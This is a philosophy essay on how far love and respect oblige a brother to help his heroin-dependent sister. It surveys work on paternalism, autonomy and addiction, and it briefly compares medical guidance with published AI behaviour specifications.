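Dana might tell Leo that she wants heroin more than a room, and that if he cared about her he would spend his money on what she wants most. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that wanting something more doesn't necessarily give a person a stronger claim to help with it. He imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim on strangers for help with the monument is weaker than his claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both would cost them the same. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument, given how much it means to him.

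Scanlon argues against subjective standards, which measure the importance of people's claims only by their preferences. He thinks we ordinarily use objective standards instead, treating anyone's hunger as urgent but not a desire for a monument, however strong.

Scanlon's argument holds even if the man is right about his god and the monument is magnificent. So Leo could use it to put the rent ahead of the heroin without first showing that heroin is ruining Dana. He'd only have to say that having somewhere to sleep is more urgent than getting high.

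But Dana may be asking for help to avoid withdrawal rather than to get high. After six years of daily use, she'll soon have vomiting, cramps and sleeplessness if she doesn't take something, and anyone would consider relief from those urgent. That gives her a fairly strong claim to relief, though not necessarily to heroin from this dealer.

Bruenig, who quotes the monument passage on his blog, thinks Scanlon's argument is very wrong. One objection is that if the strangers follow it, they give the man food when he'd rather have stone, which saves them nothing and leaves him worse off by his own judgment. If he can, he'll sell the food and buy stone. Scanlon can answer that he is discussing what the man can claim, and that anyone who wants to give him stone may do so. Still, Scanlon himself says that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. Someone has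 to decide which needs are urgent, and if Leo decides alone, he comes close to judging Dana's happiness by his own concept of it, which Kant said he must not do.

Scanlon's man is also asking strangers for help, and we expect more from people who love us. We would expect a brother to give Dana more than what any human being urgently needs, such as a birthday present.

### Two views of what love asks

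On one view, which we can call the benefactor view, to love someone is to want their life to go well, form an opinion about what is good for them, and try to bring it about. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt holds a version of this view, on which love gives us reasons to promote the other person's well-being.

Kyla Ebels-Duggan rejected the benefactor view in *Against Beneficence* (2008) and proposed the shared-ends view, on which caring for someone means taking up their goals as one's own. *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body* (Koltonski 2016) describes her example. Your brother decides to write a novel, which gives him reasons to work out a plot, develop the characters and keep his afternoons free. It gives you a reason not to drop in on him in the afternoon, and if you share his end fully, you might read his drafts. You don't aim to write the novel yourself, because he wants to be the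 one who writes it.

Suppose your brother has chosen to write a novel. Ebels-Duggan thinks that if a project is morally permissible, his choosing it gives you a reason to help with it, even if you know of a more worthwhile one. She calls this his selection authority. She thinks a benefactor is wrong to start by asking whether writing a novel is good for him. On that approach, if he has no talent and would be happier as an accountant, the benefactor has a reason to hope that he gives up.

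David Velleman, a critic of the view that love consists of urges to care, share, please and impress, wrote that a lover like this would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". Stern and Watts disagree with him in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*. They think love has to include concern for the other person's good, because human beings are needy and depend on each other. They draw on two Danish thinkers, Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup. Løgstrup wrote that we never deal with another person without holding something of that person's life in our hands, from a passing mood to whether their life flourishes at all. He thought we must use this power for their good. Stern and Watts think this needn't make love intrusive, though Kierkegaard's way of avoiding intrusion relies on each person's relationship with God, which not everyone can accept.

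The parable of the Samaritan, who finds a wounded man on the road and tends to him, supports their view. It would be absurd for the Samaritan to ask about the man's projects first. Leo would be in the same position if he found Dana unconscious after an overdose. Ebels-Duggan could agree, because she is describing love for someone who functions well enough to be in charge of her own life, and an unconscious person doesn't. Dana's actual case is different because she is awake and asking for a lift.

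Koltonski suspects that the two views don't differ much, because achieving one's ends is a large part of having a good life. That may be true of the novel, but achieving a self-destructive goal harms the person, so the two views should diverge in that case.

A benefactor who thinks heroin is ruining Dana has an obvious reason to keep the 200 dollars. Someone who holds the shared-ends view has to find a reason among Dana's own ends, and there may well be one. She wants a room and presumably wants to be alive in ten years, and heroin makes both less likely. Leo could refuse her the money because he shares those ends.

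The shared-ends view is attractive, but someone has to decide which of Dana's ends matter most. If Leo decides, he is still acting as a benefactor, even though the ends he chooses among are hers. If Dana ranks her health above heroin but keeps buying it, Leo can refuse based on her ranking rather than his own. The shared-ends view therefore supports his refusal best when her priorities support it too. Even when they don't, he can share her life without financing every part of it, just as a sister can love a brother who collects vintage motorcycles without ever buying him one.

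Ebels-Duggan also recognises that a loved one's end gives you no reason to help if it is morally impermissible, and that after hearing their side you have to rely on your own judgement about whether it is. This would settle matters for Leo if ruining oneself were morally wrong. Kant thought it was, but many people who would refuse Dana the money think only that heroin is terrible for her.

### When a friend's judgement should decide

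Koltonski accepts the shared-ends view but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He holds that a friend can have authority over how you help as well as which ends you help with, and that sometimes you must do what she thinks best even though you disagree.

Koltonski gives the example of Clara, who is about to audition for the part of Blanche DuBois in *A Streetcar Named Desire*. It could be her big break, and she asks her close friend Rosa to spend the weekend rehearsing with her. Rosa has no plans but finds this sort of thing dull. She also thinks that Clara already knows the part and might over-prepare. Koltonski says that Rosa should help because Clara judges that she needs it.

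Koltonski considers two less demanding explanations of why Rosa should help. The first is that she should just humour Clara, but we humour people when they're being unreasonable and it isn't worth arguing, and Clara isn't being unreasonable. The second is that Rosa should count Clara's interest in making her own decisions as one of Clara's interests, weigh it against the others, and find that it outweighs them. Koltonski thinks this is condescending too, though less obviously. Clara has already weighed her interests and concluded that she needs help. If Rosa weighs them again by her own standards, she treats Clara's conclusion as only one more factor to consider.

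So Rosa should let Clara's judgement replace her own on this point, though she needn't believe that Clara is right. Koltonski calls this a duty to defer. It applies when two close friends disagree about what to do together and two conditions hold:

1. The end at stake belongs in the first place to one of them, so that she has a particular interest in deciding how to pursue it and the other doesn't.
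2. No flaw in her deliberation explains the disagreement.

The friends must also care about and trust each other, and each must be willing to defer when their positions are reversed. Otherwise one would just be taking orders from the other.

Koltonski then applies the duty to a darker case, adapted from the film *Death in Brunswick*. Thugs beat up a kitchen hand and tell him, falsely, that the cook was responsible. He attacks the cook, falls on the large fork the cook is holding, and dies. The local police are corrupt and will probably pin a murder on the cook, who has diabetes and a heart condition and might not survive prison. If the cook hides the body, the dead man's wife and son will never know what happened. The cook's close friend Dave arrives to drive him home. Dave has the only working phone and works at a cemetery with an open grave.

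In one version, the cook wants to hide the body and Dave thinks this is wrong. In the other, the cook thinks they must call the police, while Dave thinks hiding the body would be permissible. Koltonski assumes the moral question is hard enough that both men can be reasonable despite disagreeing. He concludes that in both versions Dave should do what the cook thinks is right.

The second version matters more for self-destructive goals, because Dave has to hand over his phone so that his friend can do something likely to wreck the friend's own life. Koltonski says Dave would be acting paternalistically if he overruled his friend for the friend's own good, and would be holding himself apart from his friend if he refused in order to keep his own conscience clear. The duty to defer therefore isn't limited to harmless requests.

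Koltonski's duty still doesn't oblige Leo to hand over the 200 dollars, because it concerns how friends pursue an end they already share. Dave and the cook both want to keep the cook out of prison, and they disagree about what they may do to achieve it. Leo doesn't share Dana's end of taking heroin.

The second condition is also doubtful in Dana's case. If craving has distorted her reasoning, Leo needn't defer to it. But he would have to judge that himself, and Koltonski admits that deciding whether a friend's judgement is reasonable is a risky moral decision. Koltonski worries that friends will be too generous, though after six years Leo might be too harsh.

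Koltonski also allows a friend to act on his own judgement when he has enough at stake himself. Dave may do so if calling the police would make him a murder suspect. Leo could be arrested outside the dealer's flat, which gives him some excuse for refusing the lift, but less for refusing the rent.

The argument does apply to some dangerous choices. Suppose a woman with cancer turns down another round of chemotherapy, which might give her an extra year, because she wants a clear head to finish a book. She asks a close friend to drive her home from the hospital. He wants her to finish the book and thinks she could do it after the treatment. The decision is mainly hers, and she has thought about it carefully. If Koltonski is right, the friend should drive her home, even though he believes the choice will shorten her life. Similarly, if Dana wanted to stop using heroin and asked for a lift to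 a clinic a hundred miles away, Leo should take her there even if he would have chosen the one in town.

It's less clear that explaining these cases requires a duty to defer. Rosa might reason that it's Clara's audition and it's only a weekend. That isn't condescending, because she hasn't recalculated Clara's interests. It also gives Clara's request great weight without making it binding, so Rosa could have refused a far more demanding request, such as burying a body. Koltonski's argument works best if we already think Rosa has to do what Clara asks, and many people will think only that refusing would be mean.

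### Whether closeness makes refusing easier to justify

Leo might think that being Dana's brother gives him more licence to act for her good than a stranger would have. Tsai agrees, and thinks that the closer two people are, the stronger the overall case for paternalism between them. In one of his examples, a man ignores his sibling's request to stop at the liquor store because he doesn't want the sibling to become dependent on alcohol. This does seem different from a taxi driver ignoring the same request for the same reason.

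Tsai thinks siblings can be more justified than strangers in stepping in partly because of the relationship itself, not only because they know more about each other. If knowledge were the only difference, a stranger with the same information could be just as justified. He also doubts that we consent to interference when we become close to someone. People drift into friendships, for instance by taking the same bus home, without agreeing to any terms.

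Tsai's own explanation is that we let people close to us see our weaknesses. If a friend acts on the belief that you can't be trusted near a casino, she is relying on something you chose to show her, so the distrust is less insulting than it would be from someone you had just met. The same act can also mean different things from different people, so a question about your health may be kind from a friend but creepy from an acquaintance. Tsai does see limits to this, since one person's help can leave the other dependent, and even people who like being looked after don't always want others to see them as needing it.

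Baumann and Betzler think that accounts like this confuse how a friend knows there is a reason to intervene with the reason itself. Friends are often well placed to see that someone isn't thinking straight or is heading for serious harm, but the impairment or harm justifies stepping in, not the friendship. In their example, William comes out of a meeting furious with his supervisor and reaches for his phone to resign. His friend Sarah knows that he makes rash decisions when he feels slighted and regrets them later, so she takes the phone away. His state makes this permissible, and her duty to care for him as a friend makes it admirable or even required.

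If William is calm and wants only to tell the supervisor that he won't put up with such treatment, Sarah shouldn't take his phone. It would be wrong for anyone to take it, but Baumann and Betzler think it's worse coming from a friend, because friends owe each other trust and support in running their own lives, beyond the respect they owe strangers.

This seems right about taking people's phones. Refusing to help is different because a stranger needs little justification for it. If Dana asked a man in the park for 200 dollars, he could say no for any reason or none, and nobody would ask how close they were. (The taxi driver's refusal looks worse because passengers pay him to take them where they want to go.) Leo's closeness to Dana mainly increases what he owes her. He should explain his refusal honestly, which the man in the park doesn't have to do, and he should probably offer her some other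 kind of help.

Baumann and Betzler also consider what happens over time. Sam has to clean his flat before moving out, but he doesn't ask his friend Ron to help because Ron can never say no and has already taken on too much. Ron is a little hurt when he finds out. Not asking him this once is arguably considerate, but if Sam never asked him for anything again, Ron could fairly conclude that Sam thinks he can't manage his own time.

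Leo faces the same danger. He can refuse to pay for heroin and otherwise remain an ordinary brother. But money is easy to divert, so he may start to examine every request for bus fare or a winter coat in case the money is really for heroin. Each suspicion may be reasonable, but after a year of this he would be acting more like Dana's probation officer than a brother.

### A will that settles the matter and a will that has weight

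Rosa and Leo both have to decide what role another person's wishes should play in their thinking. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) shows that one can do exactly what someone wants, because they want it, and still fail to respect them.

His example is Bob, who is in hospital after a stroke and can't get enough nutrition without a feeding tube. Inserting it carries little risk. Bob is competent and understands all this, but he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk and refuses it. His doctor obviously shouldn't operate. But suppose she reaches that conclusion by considering what would be best for Bob. She weighs the benefits of the tube against his opposition to it, decides that his opposition outweighs them, and tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could reasonably answer that it wasn't her decision to make.

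Groll says this doctor treated Bob's will as substantially decisive, meaning that it was the weightiest consideration in her assessment of his good. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that it settled whether she operates and made her assessment of his good irrelevant to that decision.

Carl needs the same operation and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so someone else has to decide for him, but that person should still take his refusal seriously. Forcing surgery on Carl might traumatise him, and Groll thinks that even someone who isn't medically competent may be better off for having some say in his own life. Carl's refusal could therefore outweigh everything else, but it would not settle the matter in the way that Bob's does.

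The more evidence we have that an expert is wrong, the less reason we have to believe her. Bob's refusal doesn't lose its force in this way when the doctor finds more evidence that the tube would help him. The doctor can try to persuade him, but she can't treat his refusal as bad advice about his health.

Unlike Bob, however, Dana is requesting something rather than refusing it. Groll notes that Bob's right to refuse surgery doesn't necessarily give him a right to demand it, since the doctor may have her own reasons not to operate. More generally, wanting something for your own good doesn't entitle you to it. For example, a hundred dollars from someone else's wallet might do you good, but you have no claim to it.

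Groll considers the view that Bob could at least demand that the doctor not refuse him purely for his own good. This is close to the right Groll later defended with the example of the car keys, but in 2012 he had doubts about it. In his example, Eleanor owns a company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria for the sake of her employees' health, though they have unanimously told her not to. Zella, who owns another company, introduces the same ban after her employees petition for it. She agrees it will be good for them, but doesn't think she needs their permission. Groll thinks that only Eleanor acts wrongly. Yet if employees have authority over decisions made for their own good, both groups have it, and neither owner defers to it.

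He suggested that the difference lies in Eleanor's attitude. She acts partly because she thinks her employees are judging badly, and Zella has no such thought. He admitted it's hard to say why this would make Eleanor's act wrong if her opinion of their judgement is correct, and he has since largely abandoned explanations of this kind.

His distinction is useful even without that explanation. Dana's will should settle whether Leo may search her room or flush her heroin, unless she is no longer competent to decide. If Leo weighs her objection against the health benefits, he makes the same mistake as Bob's doctor, even if he ends up leaving her things alone. But when he decides whether to give her 200 dollars, he can treat her wish as one weighty consideration, because what he does for her is partly his decision.

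Koltonski would say that even this kind of weighing can be condescending between close friends. His complaint about Rosa is much like Groll's about the doctor. But Rosa is deciding how to spend her weekend, whereas the doctor is deciding whether to operate on Bob. Rosa can consider her weekend her own without claiming any authority over Clara's career.

### Helpers who follow published rules

Doctors have written codes that set out what they owe their patients. In its 2020 guidance *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them to respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if it seems unwise. But if a patient asks for treatment that the doctor thinks wouldn't serve the patient's needs, the doctor should ask why the patient wants it. If the doctor still thinks so after discussing it, the doctor shouldn't provide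 the treatment, but should explain why and discuss the alternatives, including a second opinion.

Like Groll, the council gives a patient's refusal of treatment more weight than a request for it. It is stricter than Kant, who permits a helper to refuse a request but doesn't require it. The council also tells doctors to refuse for the patient's sake, which would be objectionable if patients had a right not to be refused for that reason. One defence is that people go to doctors partly for their judgement about what will help.

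In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. This is nearly the opposite of the doctor's rule, though it wouldn't cover Dana's purchase, which is illegal.

OpenAI's current Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives weight to both users' freedom and minimising harm. Within firm boundaries, OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and ordinarily to treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. In Groll's terms, an instruction is then very strong evidence of what the person values, but it doesn't settle the matter. A model could therefore ask whether a request for help with an extreme fast reflects what the person values.

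Chatbots differ from doctors partly in their role. A surgeon who agrees to a request has to perform the operation, whereas a chatbot usually gives information that an adult can choose not to use. But the surgeon has met the patient, while a chatbot may be unable to tell whether the person asking about the fast is a healthy adult or a fifteen-year-old with anorexia.

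## When a stated goal is the person's own

Leo knows Dana far better than a chatbot knows its users, but he can still be unsure what she wants. Suppose she tells him on Sunday afternoon that she's finished with heroin, then asks him on Tuesday night for 200 dollars to buy some. Under Groll's distinction, Dana's will settles some questions and carries weight in others, but Leo still needs to know whether Sunday's statement or Tuesday's request expresses her will. Some philosophers would answer by examining how her desires fit together, and others by examining the conditions under which she chose.

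### Frankfurt's two addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer of the first kind in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, such as a desire for heroin, and second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions. Someone has one when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats drug users has a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wants to feel a craving, to understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take anything.

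Frankfurt compared two people with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks the addict can fairly say that the force moving him isn't his own. *Addiction and autonomy* (Henden, 2023) quotes Frankfurt's description of the willing addict as "altogether delighted with his condition". This man would try to get the craving back if it faded. Frankfurt doesn't think his will is free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he does take the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

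If Dana is an unwilling addict and Leo gives her the 200 dollars, he helps satisfy a desire she is trying to defeat. If she is a willing addict, the request is her own, and he needs another reason to refuse. He could ask her whether she'd be relieved if the craving vanished overnight or would try to bring it back.

Her answer may not settle much. In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, and asked why they should be any more the person's own than the others. Dana may want to be rid of her craving only because their mother cries about it. Frankfurt's account is useful for showing that someone is divided, but we need a further reason to say that the higher desire is really hers and the lower one isn't.

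### Feinberg's voluntary choice

Feinberg, in *Harm to Self*, looked at the circumstances of the choice. On his account, a perfectly voluntary choice meets five conditions:

1. The chooser is competent, unlike an infant or someone who is severely deluded.
2. Nobody is coercing her.
3. Nobody is manipulating her by subtler means, such as hypnotic suggestion.
4. She isn't choosing out of ignorance or a mistaken belief about the facts or the likely consequences.
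5. She isn't in a temporarily distorting state, such as exhaustion, rage, intoxication or pressure to decide at once.

Hardly any choice meets all five conditions perfectly, and Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough. The riskier the conduct and the harder the harm is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice has to be. For example, we would let a tired man buy a sofa, but we would want him to sleep before he agreed to donate a kidney.

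Feinberg had discussed a case close to Leo's in an earlier article, *Legal Paternalism* (1971). A doctor tells three patients that the drug each has asked for will harm him. The first replies that the doctor is wrong, the second that he wants to be harmed, and the third that the pleasure will be worth the damage. Feinberg thought that if the doctor is right, the first patient hasn't chosen the harm. The second gives such a strange reason that others may stop and check whether he is well. But the third has knowingly accepted a risk, and Feinberg didn't think the state could overrule him merely because it disagreed about what is worth having.

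On an afternoon when she isn't in withdrawal, Dana might give the same answer as the patient who prefers the pleasure. Nobody is forcing or tricking her, and she knows heroin well, though she can't know the strength of what the dealer sells her tonight. The last of the five conditions is in doubt, because if it's been ten hours since her last dose, she is probably sweating and finding it hard to think about much else. A fatal overdose is also irreversible, so Feinberg would set the standard high.

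Frankfurt's test and Feinberg's can give different results. If Dana is glad to be a heroin user but is shaking with withdrawal, she passes Frankfurt's test and may fail Feinberg's. If she is comfortable and well informed but hates her addiction, she fails Frankfurt's. Whether she passes Feinberg's depends on whether addiction makes a choice less voluntary even without withdrawal.

### Whether craving is irresistible

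Frankfurt assumed that the unwilling addict can't resist the drug, an idea much older than his article. Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, quotes the American physician Benjamin Rush, who in 1812 described drinkers ready to walk in front of a constantly firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. If Dana's craving is that strong, Leo can learn about heroin's hold on her from her request, but very little about her decisions.

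Pickard thinks this picture of craving is false. A desire is irresistible only if the behaviour continues no matter what happens and the desire explains it. Some early experiments on rats seemed to show such behaviour. Rats that could press a lever for unlimited cocaine did so at the expense of food and water, and 90% died within three weeks.

Psychologists can test whether a desire explains behaviour like this. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then they let it eat its fill, or make it associate the food with nausea, and put it back in the chamber with the food supply turned off. If it presses less than other rats, it was pressing because it wanted the food. If it presses just as much, it is acting from habit, and the lever or a light triggers the movement regardless of what the rat wants. Rats press because they want the food at first, but after long training they press from habit.

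An animal might keep pressing out of habit rather than desire. If it presses out of desire, it should press less when it no longer wants the reward or no longer expects to get it. So an irresistible desire is unlikely to explain the pressing. The cocaine rats also had few alternatives. In 2007, Lenoir, Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweetened water.

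Pickard distinguishes three kinds of human craving. Cue-induced craving starts with a reminder, such as a text from the dealer. Goal-focused craving is for something the drug does, such as dulling pain. Attachment-based craving is more like missing a person. A person can resist any of them at least sometimes, though it may be hard. That doesn't settle how much authority Dana's choice has if she makes it while craving heroin badly.

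### A strong appetite or a shifting judgement

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu think Dana's choice may have as much authority as anyone else's. They were replying partly to Louis Charland, who argued that people dependent on heroin should be presumed unable to consent when researchers offer them the drug. According to *Problems of Control*, Charland thought compulsion biases how these people weigh the drug's risks and benefits.

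*Pleasure and addiction* (2013) sets out what Foddy and Savulescu call the liberal view. It holds that we don't know whether an addicted person values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire, that we don't know whether she acts autonomously when she takes the drug, and that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, mostly for pleasure. The first two claims admit ignorance, but Foddy and Savulescu think that without evidence to the contrary we should treat drug users like everybody else and presume that they are choosing for themselves.

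Foddy and Savulescu point out that sugar, sex and gambling also change the brain, so a brain change can't by itself show that someone has lost control. They also note that most drug users quit by the age of 35, many for ordinary reasons such as pregnancy. They distrust drug users who say that they can't help it. Most people disapprove of taking drugs for pleasure, so "I couldn't stop myself" is a much safer thing to tell a doctor than "I enjoyed it". The psychiatrist Theodore Dalrymple noticed that his patients described their addiction to him as suffering, but talked about pleasure with each other in the hallway.

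Responding to incentives is good evidence against irresistible craving but weaker evidence for autonomy, because people can respond to incentives and still be far from free, as when a shopkeeper hands over the till to a gunman.

*Pleasure and addiction* also draws on interviews with 69 addicted people. They spoke readily about pleasure, which we would not expect if stigma had taught them to hide it. But many said the pleasure had faded while their resentment at what the drug did to the rest of their lives had grown. One said, "I love using. I just don't like the shit that comes with it." Someone can value the pleasure of heroin, as this person does, without valuing a life of addiction. The interviews can't show how common this is. The people who mature out of drug use by 35 may also not be the ones clinicians worry about.

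*Autonomy and Addiction* (Levy 2006) accepts that addicted people choose to take drugs but denies that their autonomy is intact. It argues that autonomy is the ability to keep to a single idea of a good life over time. Dana can't do this if she keeps undoing on Tuesday what she decided on Sunday.

Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, tries to explain how this happens. He starts from the trouble people go to. Dana has to raise money, arrange a lift, find the dealer and then find somewhere to inject. It is hard to believe that a desire drags her through all this against her judgement. Levy thinks that by Tuesday night she really does judge that heroin is the best option, and he suggests a mechanism:

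1. A cue, such as the dealer's street, makes the brain signal that something better than expected is on offer.
2. The signal draws her attention and conflicts with her belief that heroin isn't worth it.
3. Her brain reduces the conflict by returning to an older view from the days when she took heroin occasionally and enjoyed it.
4. Once she has taken the drug, or has been away from the cues for long enough, the belief that she should stop comes back.

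The evidence for the first step comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the juice. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so the response to the drug doesn't fade, and each dose registers as better than expected. But other researchers think that dopamine makes an animal want things rather than teaching it what they are worth. Levy argues that his account could still hold if they are right, but he admits that it is speculative.

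Levy's best evidence is that few of the thousands of American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam kept using it when they got home, away from the places and people that had set off their cravings. But the soldiers had also gone back to families and jobs, which Foddy and Savulescu could point to as ordinary incentives. Levy also relied on experiments in which people who had just exercised self-control seemed to have less of it left. That evidence is weaker now, because Hagger and colleagues repeated one such experiment across 23 laboratories in 2016 and found almost no effect.

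If Levy is right, Leo needs to know what Dana thinks when she's nowhere near heroin. If she regularly wants to stop and changes her mind only around cues for the drug, her autonomy is impaired and Tuesday's request has less authority than it seems to. But Levy also says that someone who always or usually prefers to take the drug isn't impaired. Henden reports that Foddy and Savulescu go further, pointing out that people who aren't addicted also reverse their preferences all the time. Most people who break a diet keep the right to choose what they eat. Dana's reversals harm her much more than a dieter's would, but that harm doesn't by itself show that the choice isn't her own.

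### How the willing addict became willing

Suppose that Dana wants heroin on Sundays too. Frankfurt, Levy, Foddy and Savulescu would have trouble saying that her request isn't her own. Henden thinks that her autonomy may be impaired even if it is.

Henden argues that many people use drugs to manage their feelings, for example to quieten anxiety or to feel confident. When the relief wears off, the bad feelings come back worse, so they take more. Over time the drug becomes their main motivation, and hobbies, friends and work lose their emotional pull. After some years they may truly value a life with the drug. But Henden thinks they didn't shape that value in the way people normally do, by steering their attention, choosing their situations and reconsidering how they feel. He compares them to people whose values come from brainwashing. We would say a brainwashed person is less autonomous than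 someone who wants exactly the same thing but wasn't brainwashed.

Henden interviewed a man he calls John, an alcoholic who had come out of rehab at 50. John's employer had warned him that he would lose his job if he kept drinking, and his doctor had warned him that he would probably die. John knew all this, but it seemed "dim, distant, blurry and of little significance". He couldn't imagine enjoying life without alcohol, so he bought a litre of vodka and felt relieved to be drinking again. A few months later he lost his job and was temporarily unable to use his legs. He then tried abstinence. When Henden spoke to him, he had been sober for eleven years and much preferred it.

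John meets most of Feinberg's conditions. Nobody misled or threatened him, and he could have recited the risks, but he couldn't feel that they mattered. Henden describes his loss as an inability to truly want a different life, which fits John better than saying he struggled to stop and failed.

It is unclear how many people are like John. Henden cites an American report that classed 21.1 million people as needing treatment for drug or alcohol problems in 2006 but not receiving it. Only 4.5% of them felt they needed it. Some of the others were presumably willing addicts, but some may have wanted to stop and thought they could do it alone. Henden limits his claim to severe addiction, meaning six or more of the symptoms in the American psychiatric manual, and says even severe cases will vary. He acknowledges that his claim rests largely on conceptual argument and on how addiction feels.

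The argument itself also has a difficulty, because many respectable commitments crowd out a person's other interests without her choosing this. A new mother may lose touch with her friends and stop caring about her career, and nobody infers that her love for the baby isn't her own. Henden can answer that drug use, unlike parenthood, defeats its own purpose, because people take the drug to feel better and end up feeling worse. This is plausible for John. But Henden also relies on socially shared norms of healthy functioning, and Dana could ask why those norms should decide which of her values count as hers.

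### Her standards or someone else's

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* offers a more precise way to put Dana's question. We can ask whose standard a paternalist is using when he thinks someone has judged badly. In one of Ben-Moshe's cases, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, and a doctor gives it anyway because most of society thinks the patient's beliefs are mistaken. This is external paternalism, because the standard comes entirely from outside the patient.

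The other case concerns Mr. R., a married father of three who is thrown from a horse and paralysed from the neck down. A few days after the accident, competent and fully informed, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, because she and the children mattered most to him. An intern wants to refuse the request because, in the intern's view, the trauma has cut Mr. R. off from his own values. This is internal paternalism, which corrects him by his own judgements, either the ones he has long held most deeply (his true self) or the ones he would hold if he were more coherent or could imagine his future more fully (his ideal self).

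Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. Whether paternalism is internal is a separate question from whether it is weak or strong. Mr. R. has chosen a suitable means to death, so the intern would be correcting his end, but according to Mr. R.'s own values.

The intern's argument is less secure than it looks. When Mr. R. told his wife that he would always choose life, he was imagining paralysis, and now he is living with it. His earlier statement is good evidence of what he valued then, but weaker evidence that his present request is a mistake, because living with paralysis may have shown him that he wants something different.

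Leo could make the same error with Dana. If he refuses her the money because decent people don't take heroin, he is correcting her by an outside standard. He would be using her own standard if he refused because she has said for years that she wants to be a nurse, and heroin is keeping her from becoming one. But she may have lost that ambition some time ago without telling him, and a brother can easily assume that his sister's true self is the person he remembers.

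Ben-Moshe's second test is whether the person could come to accept the correction by thinking it over. If an honest conversation could persuade Dana, Leo has good reason to have one. John probably couldn't have been persuaded, since he already knew all the arguments and changed his mind only after he lost his job and ended up in hospital. Even if his ideal self wanted sobriety, John couldn't have reasoned his way to it at the time, and anyone who forced it on him would have been acting on an authority he didn't recognise.

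In *Respect for what?*, Grill thinks that we owe respect to people's choices and also to their preferences, by which he means their overall comparisons of the options. He takes respecting a choice or preference to mean seeing some reason to help bring it about, or at least not to frustrate it. Preferences that are informed and fit together deserve more respect than the rest. Grill therefore disagrees with arguments about the true self, which tend to assume that only one of Dana's wishes deserves respect and that we can ignore the others once we have found it.

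In Mill's example, a bystander may ignore a man's choice to cross an unsafe bridge. Grill thinks the choice still matters, though less than the man's wish to stay alive. He argues that our choices are part of who we are, even when we make them by mistake. For example, someone who breaks a vase he couldn't have seen isn't to blame, but he should still help pick up the pieces.

This suits Dana's case well. Her choice of heroin on Tuesday gives Leo some reason to help. If she would rather be well whenever she thinks about it with the facts in front of her, he has a stronger reason to refuse. He can refuse without deciding that the request came from somebody other than Dana, but he would still be turning down something she wanted. Grill gives no formula for weighing a choice against a preference. Leo also has to estimate Dana's informed preferences, and a brother who wants to refuse will be tempted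 to conclude that she agrees with him.

### Asking in advance to be refused

Leo would have much less to estimate if Dana had told him in advance what to do. Suppose that on Sunday she says, "If I ask you for money for heroin, say no, whatever I tell you." On Tuesday she asks for 200 dollars. Her Sunday instruction is a self-binding directive, in which a person asks others to refuse or override her later wishes. It supplies the authorisation that Groll found missing when Rob hid his keys, unless Dana withdraws it by asking for the money on Tuesday.

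The usual model is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. When he heard the song, he struggled to get free, but the crew sailed on. Almost everyone thinks the crew did right. The song lasted only a short time, and Ulysses learned nothing from it that gave him a good reason to change his mind.

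Derek Parfit described a much harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she may feel bound to the young man she loved, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from a promise she made to the young man.

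The middle-aged nobleman has changed his mind, as people do, and may have thought about it for years. He isn't ill, drugged or under a spell. His wife also has to consider the peasants, who would lose their land if she gave in. If only his own good were at stake, it would be much less clear why she should favor what he wanted at twenty-five over what he wants at fifty.

Psychiatric directives fall between these cases. People with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of depression and of mania (a state of extreme energy and often recklessness), can use them to ask in advance for hospital treatment during a future episode, even if they refuse it at the time. The law usually allows compulsory treatment only when there is a risk of serious harm to health. The ethicist Matthé Scholten, quoted by Ruhr University Bochum (2023), points out that people often harm themselves socially and financially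 well before that stage, for example by spending a lot of money while manic. Ordinary advance directives mostly state the wishes of patients who can no longer express them, whereas psychiatric directives, Bell observes in *Thwarting the diseased will*, are designed to thwart a person's future wishes.

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared three countries and found that only the Netherlands has explicit legal provision for such directives. Even there, authorisation can take more than four weeks, and a manic episode may do its damage before then. In Germany, patients can't instruct doctors to treat them by force on terms the patients have set. In England and Wales, they can ask in advance for an assessment under the Mental Health Act, and doctors can take that request into account.

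### What patients think

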